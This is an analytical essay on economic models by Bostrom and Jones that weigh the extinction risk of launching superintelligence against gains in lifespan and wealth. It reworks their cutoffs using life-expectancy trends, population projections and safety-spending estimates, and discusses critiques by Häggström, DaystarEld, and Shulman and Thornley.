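The mathematician Olle Häggström's blog post *Full speed ahead!* discusses Bostrom's 2026 paper and a recent essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a *motte-and-bailey*, the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. He says Bostrom's bold claim is that people should hurry towards superintelligence, while the modest one is that this follows if only the living count. Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work, and Häggström replies that misaligned AI could end the world before that work is done.

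Häggström also objects that the paper treats people as if they cared only about the length and quality of lives. Many people would be horrified by the offer of a thousand-year life at a substantial risk of extinction. The paper also doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody took such a risk.

Bostrom answers that the 97% figure is the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, given the model's assumptions, and not a recommendation. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

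The calculations partly support him. Häggström points out that in some cases the paper's advice is to launch immediately at a 95% risk of disaster. By the formula in the basic waiting model, this advice holds only if safety work reduces the risk by less than 0.06% a year, which is close to assuming that the work achieves nothing. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is better in the model at any risk above 19%. But "swift to harbor" is advice to speed up, and readers may remember it better than the caveats.

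Häggström's point about future generations is harder to answer within the model. Bostrom notes that the risk can also mean the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone, although the survivors of the first could have descendants. Readers of the paper have pointed out that caring even a little about this difference changes the results. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make extinction less likely, and the risk started at 50% and fell by 5% a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of 9. The risk at launch would then be 16% instead of 32%.

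### Could a pause become permanent?

If a pause on AI never ends, the AI it forgoes is lost for ever. Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent. This could happen if people cared much more about immediate dangers than distant ones. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water on every attempt. It could also happen if the people in charge were always healthy and fairly young, since each new group would have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

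Bostrom's own waiting formula doesn't produce this endless delay. Under it, people should launch once the risk falls below a fixed level, which is the same for each new generation with the same life expectancy. As long as safety keeps improving, the risk eventually falls below that level. The pause would become permanent only if people departed from the formula, for example because of the swimmer's impatience or because a public campaign had made superintelligence taboo.

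Even a small chance that a short pause would become permanent would greatly raise the expected loss from pausing. Suppose a one-year pause would make AI safe but had a 10% chance of lasting for ever. In Jones's model with half the death rate, the highest risk worth taking now to avoid the pause would rise from 0.7% to 3.7%, and more than four-fifths of the 3.7% would come from the chance of permanence. For a ten-year pause, it would rise from 6.3% to 8.7%. In Bostrom's model, which counts only living people, the figure for the one-year pause would rise from 2.4% to 11.9%.

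The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should. A strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development would have nowhere to continue. A modeller who assumes that rivals would soon break a pause therefore can't also treat it as likely to last for ever. The one-year column in the first table best fits a country that pauses alone with a lead of about a year. Someone modelling an enforceable treaty has to judge how likely governments would be to lift it.

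## How much would medicine and lifespans improve without advanced AI?

However long AI takes to arrive, the number of people who die in the meantime depends on ordinary medicine. Jones and, in his main cases, Bostrom assume that medicine would not improve without AI. They therefore count any fall below their assumed death rates as a benefit of AI, even if doctors would have achieved part of it anyway.

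### Why longer lives weigh so much

Longer lives raise the cutoff far more than wealth does because Jones counts deaths from illness and deaths from AI in the same units. A simple formula shows this. If AI carries a yearly extinction risk of δ, and people die of other causes at a rate m, then a person's chance of being alive after T years is

e^(−(δ + m)T)

Only the total yearly risk of death (δ + m) matters, whether it comes from ordinary causes or extinction. Suppose an AI cut ordinary deaths from 1% to 0.5% a year and added a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction. People's odds of survival would stay the same, and the extra wealth from AI would make them better off.

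The assumed death rate without AI therefore has a large effect on the risk cutoff. With γ = 2, a singularity, and an AI that lowers the annual death rate to 0.5%, the cutoff is 30.4% if the death rate without AI is 1%. Putting other death rates into Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 22.3% if the rate without AI is 0.8%, and 6.1% if it is 0.5%. In the last case AI brings only wealth, because people would live just as long without it. The baseline's growth rate has a much smaller effect on this cutoff.

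Much of AI's medical benefit depends on whether living far beyond 70 adds much to a life. Bostrom rejects the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. He argues that people undervalue long lives because old age now brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their time, but weak evidence about how anyone would value their 900th year.

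In Bostrom's risk-averse version of the model, extra years lose value only gradually. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. A life of 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 lives of 40 years, instead of 35. In a choice between those two lifespans, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 93%.

### How fast are lives getting longer?

Life expectancy at birth was 73.3 years worldwide in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. That was 8.4 years more than in 1995, a gain of about 0.29 years per calendar year. The United Nations projects 77.4 years for 2054, a gain of only 0.14 years per calendar year, about half the recent rate.

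The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted the rise in global life expectancy, a kind of shock that a model with a constant death rate leaves out. World Health Organization estimates put life expectancy at 73.4 years in 2019 and 73.3 in 2023 (Global Issues, *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says*, 2026). In between, it fell to 71.5 (The New Indian Express, *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag*, 2026).

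Much of the past gain came from poor countries catching up, so the highest life expectancy in any country is a better measure of how fast the best conditions improve. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), which uses UN data, puts that record at 71.6 years in 1950, in Norway and San Marino, and 86.7 in 2026, in Monaco. The record has risen by about a year every five years. Monaco is tiny and rich, so its figure probably overstates what medicine alone can do.

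Wealth doesn't guarantee gains in life expectancy. The United States ranks 64th in 2026, at 79.8 years, behind Chile, Costa Rica and Albania, and its gain since 1950 is the sixth-smallest of 237 countries and territories. Poorer countries do better with the same medical knowledge, so part of the American shortfall must have other causes. Americans could therefore gain several years of life without AI or any new discovery.

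Global Issues reports that noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000. In low-income countries, infectious diseases accounted for less than half of deaths for the first time. Dementia rose from the 19th most common cause of death to the fifth, and deaths from it tripled. Vaccines and clean water can prevent many early deaths cheaply, but they do much less against age-related diseases.

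However, life expectancy at age 80 is still rising worldwide, according to *Living Longer at Age 80* (Chamie, 2026).

People can live longer without living in better health. In 2023 they could expect 62.8 years in good health and 10.5 years in worse health, compared with 10.2 years in worse health in 2019. Jones's formula counts only deaths, so it would show no medical benefit if AI cured chronic pain or depression without preventing any deaths.

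### Would ordinary progress change the cutoff?

Jones's 1% death rate implies a life expectancy of 100 years, longer than any country has today. Life expectancy would reach 100 in about 2116 at the world's pace since 1995, or in about 2219 at the slower pace the UN projects. So Jones's baseline doesn't understate how long people will live in the next few decades. But it leaves out improvement, which matters because the cutoff depends mainly on how much lower the death rate is with AI than without it.

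The table shows how the cutoff changes when the death rate without AI starts at 1% and then falls. All the figures are new calculations from Jones's model, assuming γ = 2 and an AI that immediately brings a singularity and a 0.5% death rate.

| Medicine without AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Never improves (Jones) | 30.4% |
| Death rate falls at the UN's projected pace, for ever | 27% |
| Death rate halves after 100 years | 27% |
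| Death rate falls at the pace of 1995–2024, for ever | 22% |
| Death rate halves after 50 years | 21% |
| Death rate halves after 20 years | 14% |
| Death rate halves after 10 years | 10% |

In the two "pace" rows, the death rate falls each year by the same percentage that life expectancy rises, which is 0.18% for the UN's projection and 0.42% for the recent past.

Continued ordinary progress lowers the cutoff by three to eight percentage points. A medical breakthrough within a few decades would lower it by much more. Two people who agree about everything to do with AI could therefore reach cutoffs of 27% and 14% if one expects the UN's forecast to hold and the other expects a treatment for ageing in the 2040s.

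### Treating diseases or slowing ageing

Such a breakthrough would have to differ in kind from most medical progress. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, a regularity known as the Gompertz law. If a new treatment halved the risk of death at every age, a 78-year-old would face the risk that a 70-year-old faces now. Life expectancy would rise by about eight years, because the risk would keep doubling from its lower level.

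By the same arithmetic, curing the world's biggest killer would add only about two years. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood, killed about 9.5 million people in 2023, or roughly 15% of everyone who died. Somebody saved from a heart attack at 80 still faces cancer, stroke and dementia. (The two-year figure assumes that heart disease causes the same share of deaths at every age.)

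Jones's model has no ageing. Everyone faces the same 1% risk of death each year, so halving that risk doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. To double life expectancy from 80 to 160 in a real population, doctors would have to cut death rates at every age about a thousandfold, unless they could slow ageing.

This cuts the expected benefit of both AI and ordinary medicine. Suppose AI halves death rates at every age, raising life expectancy from 80 years to 88. In a population of constant size, the yearly death rate would then fall from 1.25% to about 1.14%. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 12% for a singularity that brings this improvement, compared with 7.6% for one that brings no health benefit. The 30% cutoff requires AI to double life expectancy, a much bigger achievement than "halving the death rate" suggests.

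Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing, so that people's death rate would stay as low as that of healthy 20-year-olds. He calls the resulting life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

### How many people die during a wait?

Bostrom's baseline also leaves out ageing, which makes waiting look more deadly than it is. He gets the 40 remaining years from life expectancy at birth. That figure is slightly too low because people who have reached 30 have already survived the dangers of childhood. The larger problem is that he converts the 40 years into a constant annual risk of death of 1 in 40 (2.5%).

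Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and few of them will die soon, so deaths will not be spread evenly over the next 40 years. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of a population of 8.2 billion, less than a third of the annual rate in his model.

The best time to launch depends heavily on the death rate. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch in the basic waiting model is when the risk falls to 19% at Bostrom's death rate, or 6% at the real one. If the risk starts at 50%, using the real rate lengthens the best wait from 9 years to about 20. The model counts only people alive today, so their death rate would rise as they aged. If it reached 1.1%, the best wait would be about 16 years.

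The 97% cutoff for "now or never" barely changes, because it depends on how many years people have left in total. Only the case for hurrying gets weaker. The claim that a ten-year pause would deprive a fifth of humanity of their chance of a very long life relies on the 2.5% figure. At the current death rate, the pause would deprive about 7% of people of that chance, or somewhat more once ageing is included.

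People also differ widely from the average. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch because they are more likely to die during a delay. Young people can wait more safely, and they have decades of ordinary medical progress ahead of them. Extrapolating recent trends in rich countries, he finds that total lifespans would be shortest for people who are about 80 now. Children would live longer because medicine will have improved by the time they are old, and centenarians have already outlived most people. A planner who gives extra weight to people with the shortest lives would therefore favour an earlier launch in rich countries.

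### Trials and rollout

A new drug normally has to pass three rounds of human trials, and it commonly takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval. AI can shorten the search for a promising molecule, but researchers still have to test it in people.

Bostrom argues against expecting systems just short of superintelligence to reduce mortality quickly, because many innovations need extensive trials and then more time to spread around the world. Yet in his model, mortality drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as people successfully launch superintelligence, even though its medicines would presumably need testing and distribution too.

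In Jones's model, such delays lower the cutoff moderately. If AI brings infinite wealth immediately but takes ten years to halve the death rate, the cutoff falls from 30.4% to 27%. If it takes 20 years, the cutoff is 24%. If AI medicine takes ten years and ordinary medicine would achieve the same result in 50 years, the cutoff is 17.5%.

In Bostrom's model, a delay between the launch of advanced AI and the arrival of its medical treatments hardly changes the best launch date. If treatments took ten years to arrive, life expectancy after a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100. But each year of waiting to launch would still push the treatments back by a year, so people would have almost the same reason to hurry. The result changes if researchers can use a powerful system to design treatments before launching it at full scale, because trials could then run while the launch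 is paused, and fewer people would die because of the pause.

A very effective treatment might also need only a short trial. Suppose researchers give a drug to 5,000 people aged about 70 and a placebo to another 5,000, and 2% of the placebo group die within a year. If the drug halves the risk, about 50 people die in the drug group and 100 in the placebo group, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Drugs with smaller effects need bigger or longer trials. But no short trial could confirm that a treatment keeps people young for centuries, or rule out harm that appears after 20 years.

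Distribution may be the harder problem. A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that its calculations assume everyone gets a longer life, when countries, companies or rich families might keep the treatments to themselves. In the reader's extreme case, where only 3,000 billionaires benefit, the world's average remaining life would rise by about four hours. If 10% of people got 1,400 years and the rest got 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 77%. If only 1% got 1,400 years, it would be 25%. These cutoffs are based on average remaining life, but people who expected to miss out would have no reason to accept any risk for the sake of longer life.

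The same objection applies to ordinary medicine. Nigeria's life expectancy is 55 years and Monaco's is almost 32 years higher, although doctors everywhere can draw on much the same science. A baseline in which poor countries receive existing treatments faster would include many lives saved without new technology.

### Does medical AI belong in the baseline?

Some of the medical progress that people credit to advanced AI may come from narrower systems that already exist. Jones cites AI for protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images as signs that an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year would also lower mortality. They are also reasons to expect some fall in mortality without such an AI, since predicting a protein's shape doesn't require a system that can run a company or improve its own code.

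If AI capability were frozen, or AI were used only as a tool, these systems would stay in use and continue to spread. A modeller should then credit stronger AI only with what it adds to them. If existing systems could eventually achieve half the improvement that Jones credits to AI, the death rate without stronger AI would be 0.75%. The formula would then give a cutoff of 20%, a third lower than Jones's.

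That calculation applies the lower death rate from the start, so it overstates the effect of treatments that are still in development. The trial delays apply to medicines from narrow AI just as they do to those from superintelligence. Jones's 30% is therefore reasonable for a planner who expects existing AI to do little for health in the next few decades, and too high for one who expects it to do a lot.

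One commenter on Bostrom's paper makes a broader version of this argument, objecting that the paper offers a false choice between superintelligence, which solves nearly everything, and a future in which people become no wiser or more capable. The commenter argues that people could get very ambitious benefits from technology, including AI, without building autonomous systems that are good at everything. Bostrom allows for this in principle, writing that a breakthrough against ageing could come from weaker AI, specialised uses of a powerful system that isn't fully deployed, or research that doesn't involve AI.

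Weaker AI could also make a late pause more attractive than an early one. In a reply to comments, Bostrom notes that AI might speed up longevity medicine before it reaches superintelligence, so people would have better medical tools during a later pause. Under a ban on all AI, people would lack those tools, and more of them would die waiting.

### What if mortality changed before the launch?

Bostrom tests what happens if death rates change around the time a powerful system becomes available. In one set of cases, mortality falls from 1 in 40 a year to 1 in 1,400, the rate he expects after a successful launch. In another, it doubles to 1 in 20. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching if the system is ready today.

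| Yearly risk of death while waiting | Discount rate | AI risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 (unchanged) | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 20 | 3% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 24.7 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 41.2 years |

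The waits of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows in steps. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. The best time for people to stop waiting is often the end of one of these periods, when progress slows.

People who have almost stopped dying would still wait only six years to reduce a 50% risk, mainly because they are impatient. A 3% discount rate reduces the value of the future by 3% a year even if nobody dies. Mortality of 2.5% raises the total to 5.5%, and removing nearly all of that mortality lowers the total only to about 3.1%. Life after the launch is also better in these cases, so people give up something by waiting even if nobody dies. At a 1.5% discount rate, the waits are much longer, though part of that increase comes from the lower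 discount rate itself.

The effect also shrinks if the system is some years away. If it takes ten years to build and the risk falls by 5% a year as safety improves, a starting risk of 50% drops to about 30% by the time the system is ready. The best pause is then 1.3 years with normal mortality and 1.5 years if mortality collapses.

Bostrom thinks a sudden change is more likely to be for the worse, because systems close to superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war, while medical gains would arrive slowly. He sees this as a reason to keep pauses short.

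Expecting mortality to fall would be enough to change people's plans, even before it fell. In Bostrom's example, people foresee a 90% fall in age-related decline after 5 years. A 50-year wait would then carry the same risk of death as 9.5 years at the old rate, because 45 of the 50 years would have a tenth of the old risk. About 21% of people would die during the wait, compared with 71% if the rate stayed the same. It could make sense to launch advanced AI after those 50 years, when safety research had made the danger very small.

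The example assumes that the 90% fall applies to the whole yearly risk of death. Under the Gompertz law, a treatment that cut the risk by 90% at every age would give people the risk of someone about 27 years younger, but that risk would then rise again as they aged. A 40-year-old would very probably survive a 50-year wait, but many 70-year-olds would not. To produce the survival rates in the example, a treatment would have to slow ageing rather than improve health only once.

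### Does Bostrom's paper neglect life extension without superintelligence?

In comments on the paper, a writer called DaystarEld complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but treats other routes to long life as a side case. DaystarEld argued that the main tables are built on the unstated assumption that radical life extension has almost no chance without superintelligence, and asked for the odds of a breakthrough in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. He or she described the paper's real viewpoint as that of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family".

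A defender of the paper replied that the 97% figure comes only from the simplest model, that Bostrom considers medical breakthroughs in the cases above, and that he openly discusses how the interests of the old and the sick differ from those of the young. DaystarEld answered, fairly, that Bostrom uses those cases to show what would follow if mortality fell but never estimates how likely that is.

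Bostrom agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays to AI worthwhile for people alive today. He wrote that technical progress had been slow so far, and that it would be hard to achieve much worldwide if treatments were expensive. He was more doubtful about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, because few people want it. He thought that if people could become safe individually and collectively, those who count only the living should favour much slower and more cautious AI development. He gave no probabilities, and DaystarEld asked for a numerical forecast.

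In Bostrom's basic model, building advanced AI now is better than never building it if the risk of extinction is below 97%. A 10% chance that ordinary medicine will give people 1,400-year lives in 30 years' time lowers that cutoff to 93%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 74%.

If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait in the basic model is about nine years. It becomes better to wait 20 years, and launch only if the breakthrough hasn't happened, once the chance of a breakthrough by then exceeds about 40%.

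Current trends give little support for odds as high as 40%. Supporters of life extension define "escape velocity" as the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year every year. The highest national life expectancy has risen a fifth as fast since 1950, and the UN expects the world average to rise about a seventh as fast. A drug that slows ageing could still break from these trends, which mostly reflect treatments for particular diseases.

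DaystarEld's conclusion may still hold, but for a different reason. The 40% figure uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year. At the actual rate of 0.76%, the optimal wait in the same model is about 28 years even with no breakthrough expected, or about 20 years if the rate rises to 1.2% as the population ages.

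## How many people does the future without AI contain?

The number of future births matters only to a planner who counts people not yet born. Bostrom counts only existing people in his 2026 paper, so his results would be the same whether the world had one billion people or 100 billion in 2200. How many existing people would die during a delay depends on ordinary medicine.

For a planner who counts everybody equally and doesn't discount the future, the choice between a future with AI and one without depends almost entirely on how many people each contains. If people live equally well in both, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 90% for an AI future with ten times as many life-years.

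Jones's planner comes between these two. In his second model, population growth matters, but only as part of the discount rate.

### When will the world's population peak?

The UN (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one it made a decade earlier. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) cites the UN's projection that the population will pass 10 billion in 2061.

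Rival forecasters expect an earlier and lower peak. In 2020, researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) predicted a peak of 9.7 billion around 2064, as MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy* reports. *Terra Incognita* (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

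Few population projections go beyond 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, is one that does. In its central projection, the population peaks around 2080 and falls by only 2.4% by 2100, but falls another 58% by 2300.

| Projection | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|
| UN | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.2 billion in 2100 |
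| IIASA, central path | About 10.2 billion around 2080 | About 10 billion in 2100, 4.2 billion in 2300 |
| IHME | 9.7 billion around 2064 | 8.8 billion in 2100 |
| Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 billion in 2056 | Falling |

The forecasters disagree mainly about how fast birth rates will fall. A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children each on average, or slightly more where many children die young. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts the current world average at 2.24 and projects that it will fall below 2.1 around 2050. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick estimate a similar average for 2026, 2.2 or lower, but they think the world has probably already dropped below replacement. They also find that fertility is still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any. Population would keep growing for about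 30 years anyway, because the large generations already born will have children of their own.

The projections differ far more after 2100. IIASA's highest path has 1.6 times as many people as its lowest in 2100, and 16 times as many in 2300 (more than 15 billion versus about 1 billion). The difference comes largely from how many children per woman each path assumes in the long run.

Low fertility could shrink the world's population quickly. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) follows the UN's projection to 2100 and then assumes that every country moves to the United States' 2020 fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. Each generation would then be about a fifth smaller than the one before. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

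Geruso and Spears don't treat this as a prediction, and they call it silly to follow the curve down to the last couple. But they cite Raftery and Ševčíková's forecast of a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. They also know of no low-fertility population that has returned to replacement fertility and stayed there.

### What constant growth gets wrong

A constant growth rate can't describe a population that rises and then falls. One modification of Jones's model uses a growth rate of 1% a year for the future without AI, which would give about 17 billion people in 2100 and 125 billion in 2300. IIASA's central path has 10 billion people in 2100 and 4.2 billion in 2300.

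Jones sets only the gap between impatience and the birth rate, at one percentage point, which leaves the population growth rate unspecified. His numbers fit a constant population with impatience of 2% a year, or a population that grows by 1% a year with impatience of 3%.

To see how much the shape of the population path matters, we can put IIASA's central path into Jones's welfare sum, with impatience of 2%, γ = 2 and a singularity that brings no health benefits. If the population follows the same path with and without AI, the cutoff is 7.1%, the same as Jones's. A more patient planner, with impatience of 0.5%, would accept an extinction risk of 3.9%, up from 2.9% on Jones's path. The cutoff rises because fewer people live in the distant future, when the world would be rich even without AI, so ordinary growth is worth a little less.

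The cutoff changes much more if AI changes the population. If AI stopped the decline and the world stayed at its 2080 peak forever, the cutoff would be about 12% for the first planner and 37% for the patient one.

There is little evidence that AI would do this. Geruso and Spears write that nobody yet knows why fertility is falling almost everywhere, and that government policies have rarely, if ever, produced large and lasting changes in it. The IMF lists AI among the things that could affect fertility, without saying in which direction. Infinite wealth might make large families easier, but people in richer countries have generally had fewer children.

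### Three ways to treat births

Lower mortality raises the population only if people keep having children, and Jones's result depends heavily on how many they have. Jones assumes births are a constant share of the population. His example with a fixed number of births leaves out discounting and consumption growth.

The table applies the fixed number of births to the main model, where AI brings a singularity and halves the death rate. It assumes that the population would be constant without AI. All figures except those in the first row are new calculations. The patient planner comes from Jones's own test and has an effective discount rate of 0.55% without AI.

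| What happens to births when AI halves deaths | Cutoff, usual planner | Cutoff, patient planner |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of the population each year (Jones) | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| Same number of babies each year | 23% | 34% |
| Births fall until the population is constant | 7.1% | 3.1% |

If the number of births stays fixed, the population doubles and then stops growing. This lowers the usual planner's cutoff by only about a quarter, because much of the growth that Jones assumes lies far in the future. The population assumption matters far more for the patient planner.

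In the bottom row, people live twice as long, but the cutoff is no higher than if AI had done nothing for their health, because the number of people alive at any time doesn't change. Many people would find that absurd, because they care about staying alive themselves. Bostrom's approach, which starts from the interests of living people, would suit them better.

### What are extra people worth?

The modification mentioned above lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year, on the reasoning that an AI able to double lifespans and deliver unlimited wealth could surely change birth rates too. This raises the cutoff from 30% in the original model to 52%.

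The highest extinction risk the planner will accept rises with population growth, until the planner accepts certain extinction. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, this cutoff is 30% with an extra half a percentage point of growth, 54% with one point, and 77% with one and a half points. At two points, welfare becomes infinite. A planner who accepted several such gambles in a row would almost certainly cause extinction.

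The modification therefore also includes planners who value each extra person less as the population grows, much as people value each extra dollar less as they get richer.

| How the planner values numbers | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Every extra person counts in full | 52% |
| Every doubling of the population adds the same amount (logarithmic) | 36% |
| The value of extra people falls faster still | 8% |

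The 8% is close to the model's result for wealth alone. With eight billion people already alive, this planner sees almost no value in adding more, so almost all the gain comes from higher consumption. Extinction is still a disaster for this planner because nearly all the value comes from the first few billion people.

The 36% is less reliable because, under the logarithmic rule, the cutoff depends on the unit in which the modeller counts people. With γ = 2 and impatience of 3%, the cutoff is about 10% if the modeller counts in individuals, 19% in billions, and 53% in multiples of today's population. The last choice gives today's population a value of zero, the same as extinction, which makes the gamble look far too attractive. A modeller who gives additional people diminishing value needs to decide what a world of eight billion is worth compared with an empty one, and economics has no agreed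 way to measure that.

### Digital minds and space settlement

The largest populations in this debate depend on technologies that might not exist for a long time, such as those needed to settle other planets or create digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). A modeller who counts these populations only in the future with AI assumes much of the answer.

Houlden adds such population growth to Jones's first model. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI runs, the rule for when to switch it off becomes

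v(c) = g / (δ − n)

In the planner's decision, population growth from AI offsets extinction risk one for one. At a risk of 2% a year, Jones's planner never switches the AI on. If the AI also adds 1% a year to the population, the net risk in the planner's rule falls to 1%, and a planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years. The actual risk is still 2% a year, so the chance of extinction over those years is 55%. If the population growth rate n is as large as the extinction risk δ, the planner never has a reason to stop.

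This treatment assumes that the population grows only while AI runs. That may be right for digital minds, if people can't build them without transformative AI, but it's less clear for space settlement. At 2% growth, people would be about 50 times richer in 200 years, and they might settle other planets without superintelligence. A shrinking population would make this harder, partly because it could slow growth.

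If AI arrives late rather than never, the baseline gets the digital minds too. Suppose AI brings a singularity and immediately multiplies the number of people, biological or digital, by ten. With γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2%, Jones's formula gives these cutoffs:

| When the future without early AI gets the same technology | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 91% |
| 50 years late | 58% |
| 10 years late | 17% |
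| 1 year late | 2% |

A planner who doesn't discount gets even more extreme results. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people living on Earth at a time for 500 million years, or about 50 quadrillion lives. Geruso and Spears's low-fertility world has fewer than 30 billion still to come. If a modeller used the first number for the AI future and the second for the baseline, the planner would accept any extinction risk below 99.9999%. With 50 quadrillion lives in both, the planner would accept almost none. A modeller shouldn't mix the two figures, because MacAskill describes what could happen if people overcame every obstacle, while Geruso and Spears work out what follows from present birth rates.

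Counting digital minds also changes the value of a catastrophe, which Jones sets at zero, because a modeller who counts them in good outcomes has to count them in bad ones too. If AI systems killed everyone but were themselves conscious, the world afterwards might contain many minds. Their lives could be good, which would raise the cutoff, or miserable, which would lower it.

### Is it enough to count the living?

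The number of future people is so uncertain that it would help if some decisions didn't depend on it. How much to spend on AI safety may be one of them. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income each year could be worthwhile, provided the spending works. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

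To allow for spending that works poorly, Jones multiplies three numbers:

share of GDP spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously guesses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of remaining life, which give 1.8%.

The full model gives much larger figures. In its main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%.

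Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, a starting risk of 0.1% makes the best share zero even if all the other inputs keep their main values. The 1% figure therefore depends on safety spending working at least moderately well, which nobody has tested at this scale.

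These results give no weight to future generations, and adding them raises the best share quickly. Jones tries one future generation as large as today's population. Solving the same equation for larger numbers gives the other new figures below.

| Future people counted | Best share of GDP for ten years |
|---|---|
| None (Jones) | 15.8% |
| As many as are alive today (Jones) | 29.5% |
| 30 billion | 40% |
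| Ten times today's population | 49% |
| 50 quadrillion | More than 99% |

The spending rises more slowly than the number of people because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves people less to live on. In the last row, people would spend a decade with almost nothing to live on.

Shulman and Thornley make a similar objection to relying on future generations in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that the appeal to an enormous future justifies extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Most voters care only to a limited degree about whether distant generations exist, so no democratic government could sustain such a policy.

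In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis alone justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They combine published estimates of the danger from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. They estimate that a ten-year package of measures, such as better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens and AI safety research, would cost under $400 billion.

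The package passes the test. Shulman and Thornley assume that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year, a very high rate, for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

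The weakness of this estimate is that the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. The benefit to living Americans would still cover the cost if the package lowered the risk by about 0.08 points, but not if the reduction were 0.05. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Their calculation also leaves out smaller disasters and the lives of people in other countries, which would add to the benefits.

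Under Shulman and Thornley's approach, longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) would persuade voters to pay for extras such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. They claim this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first.

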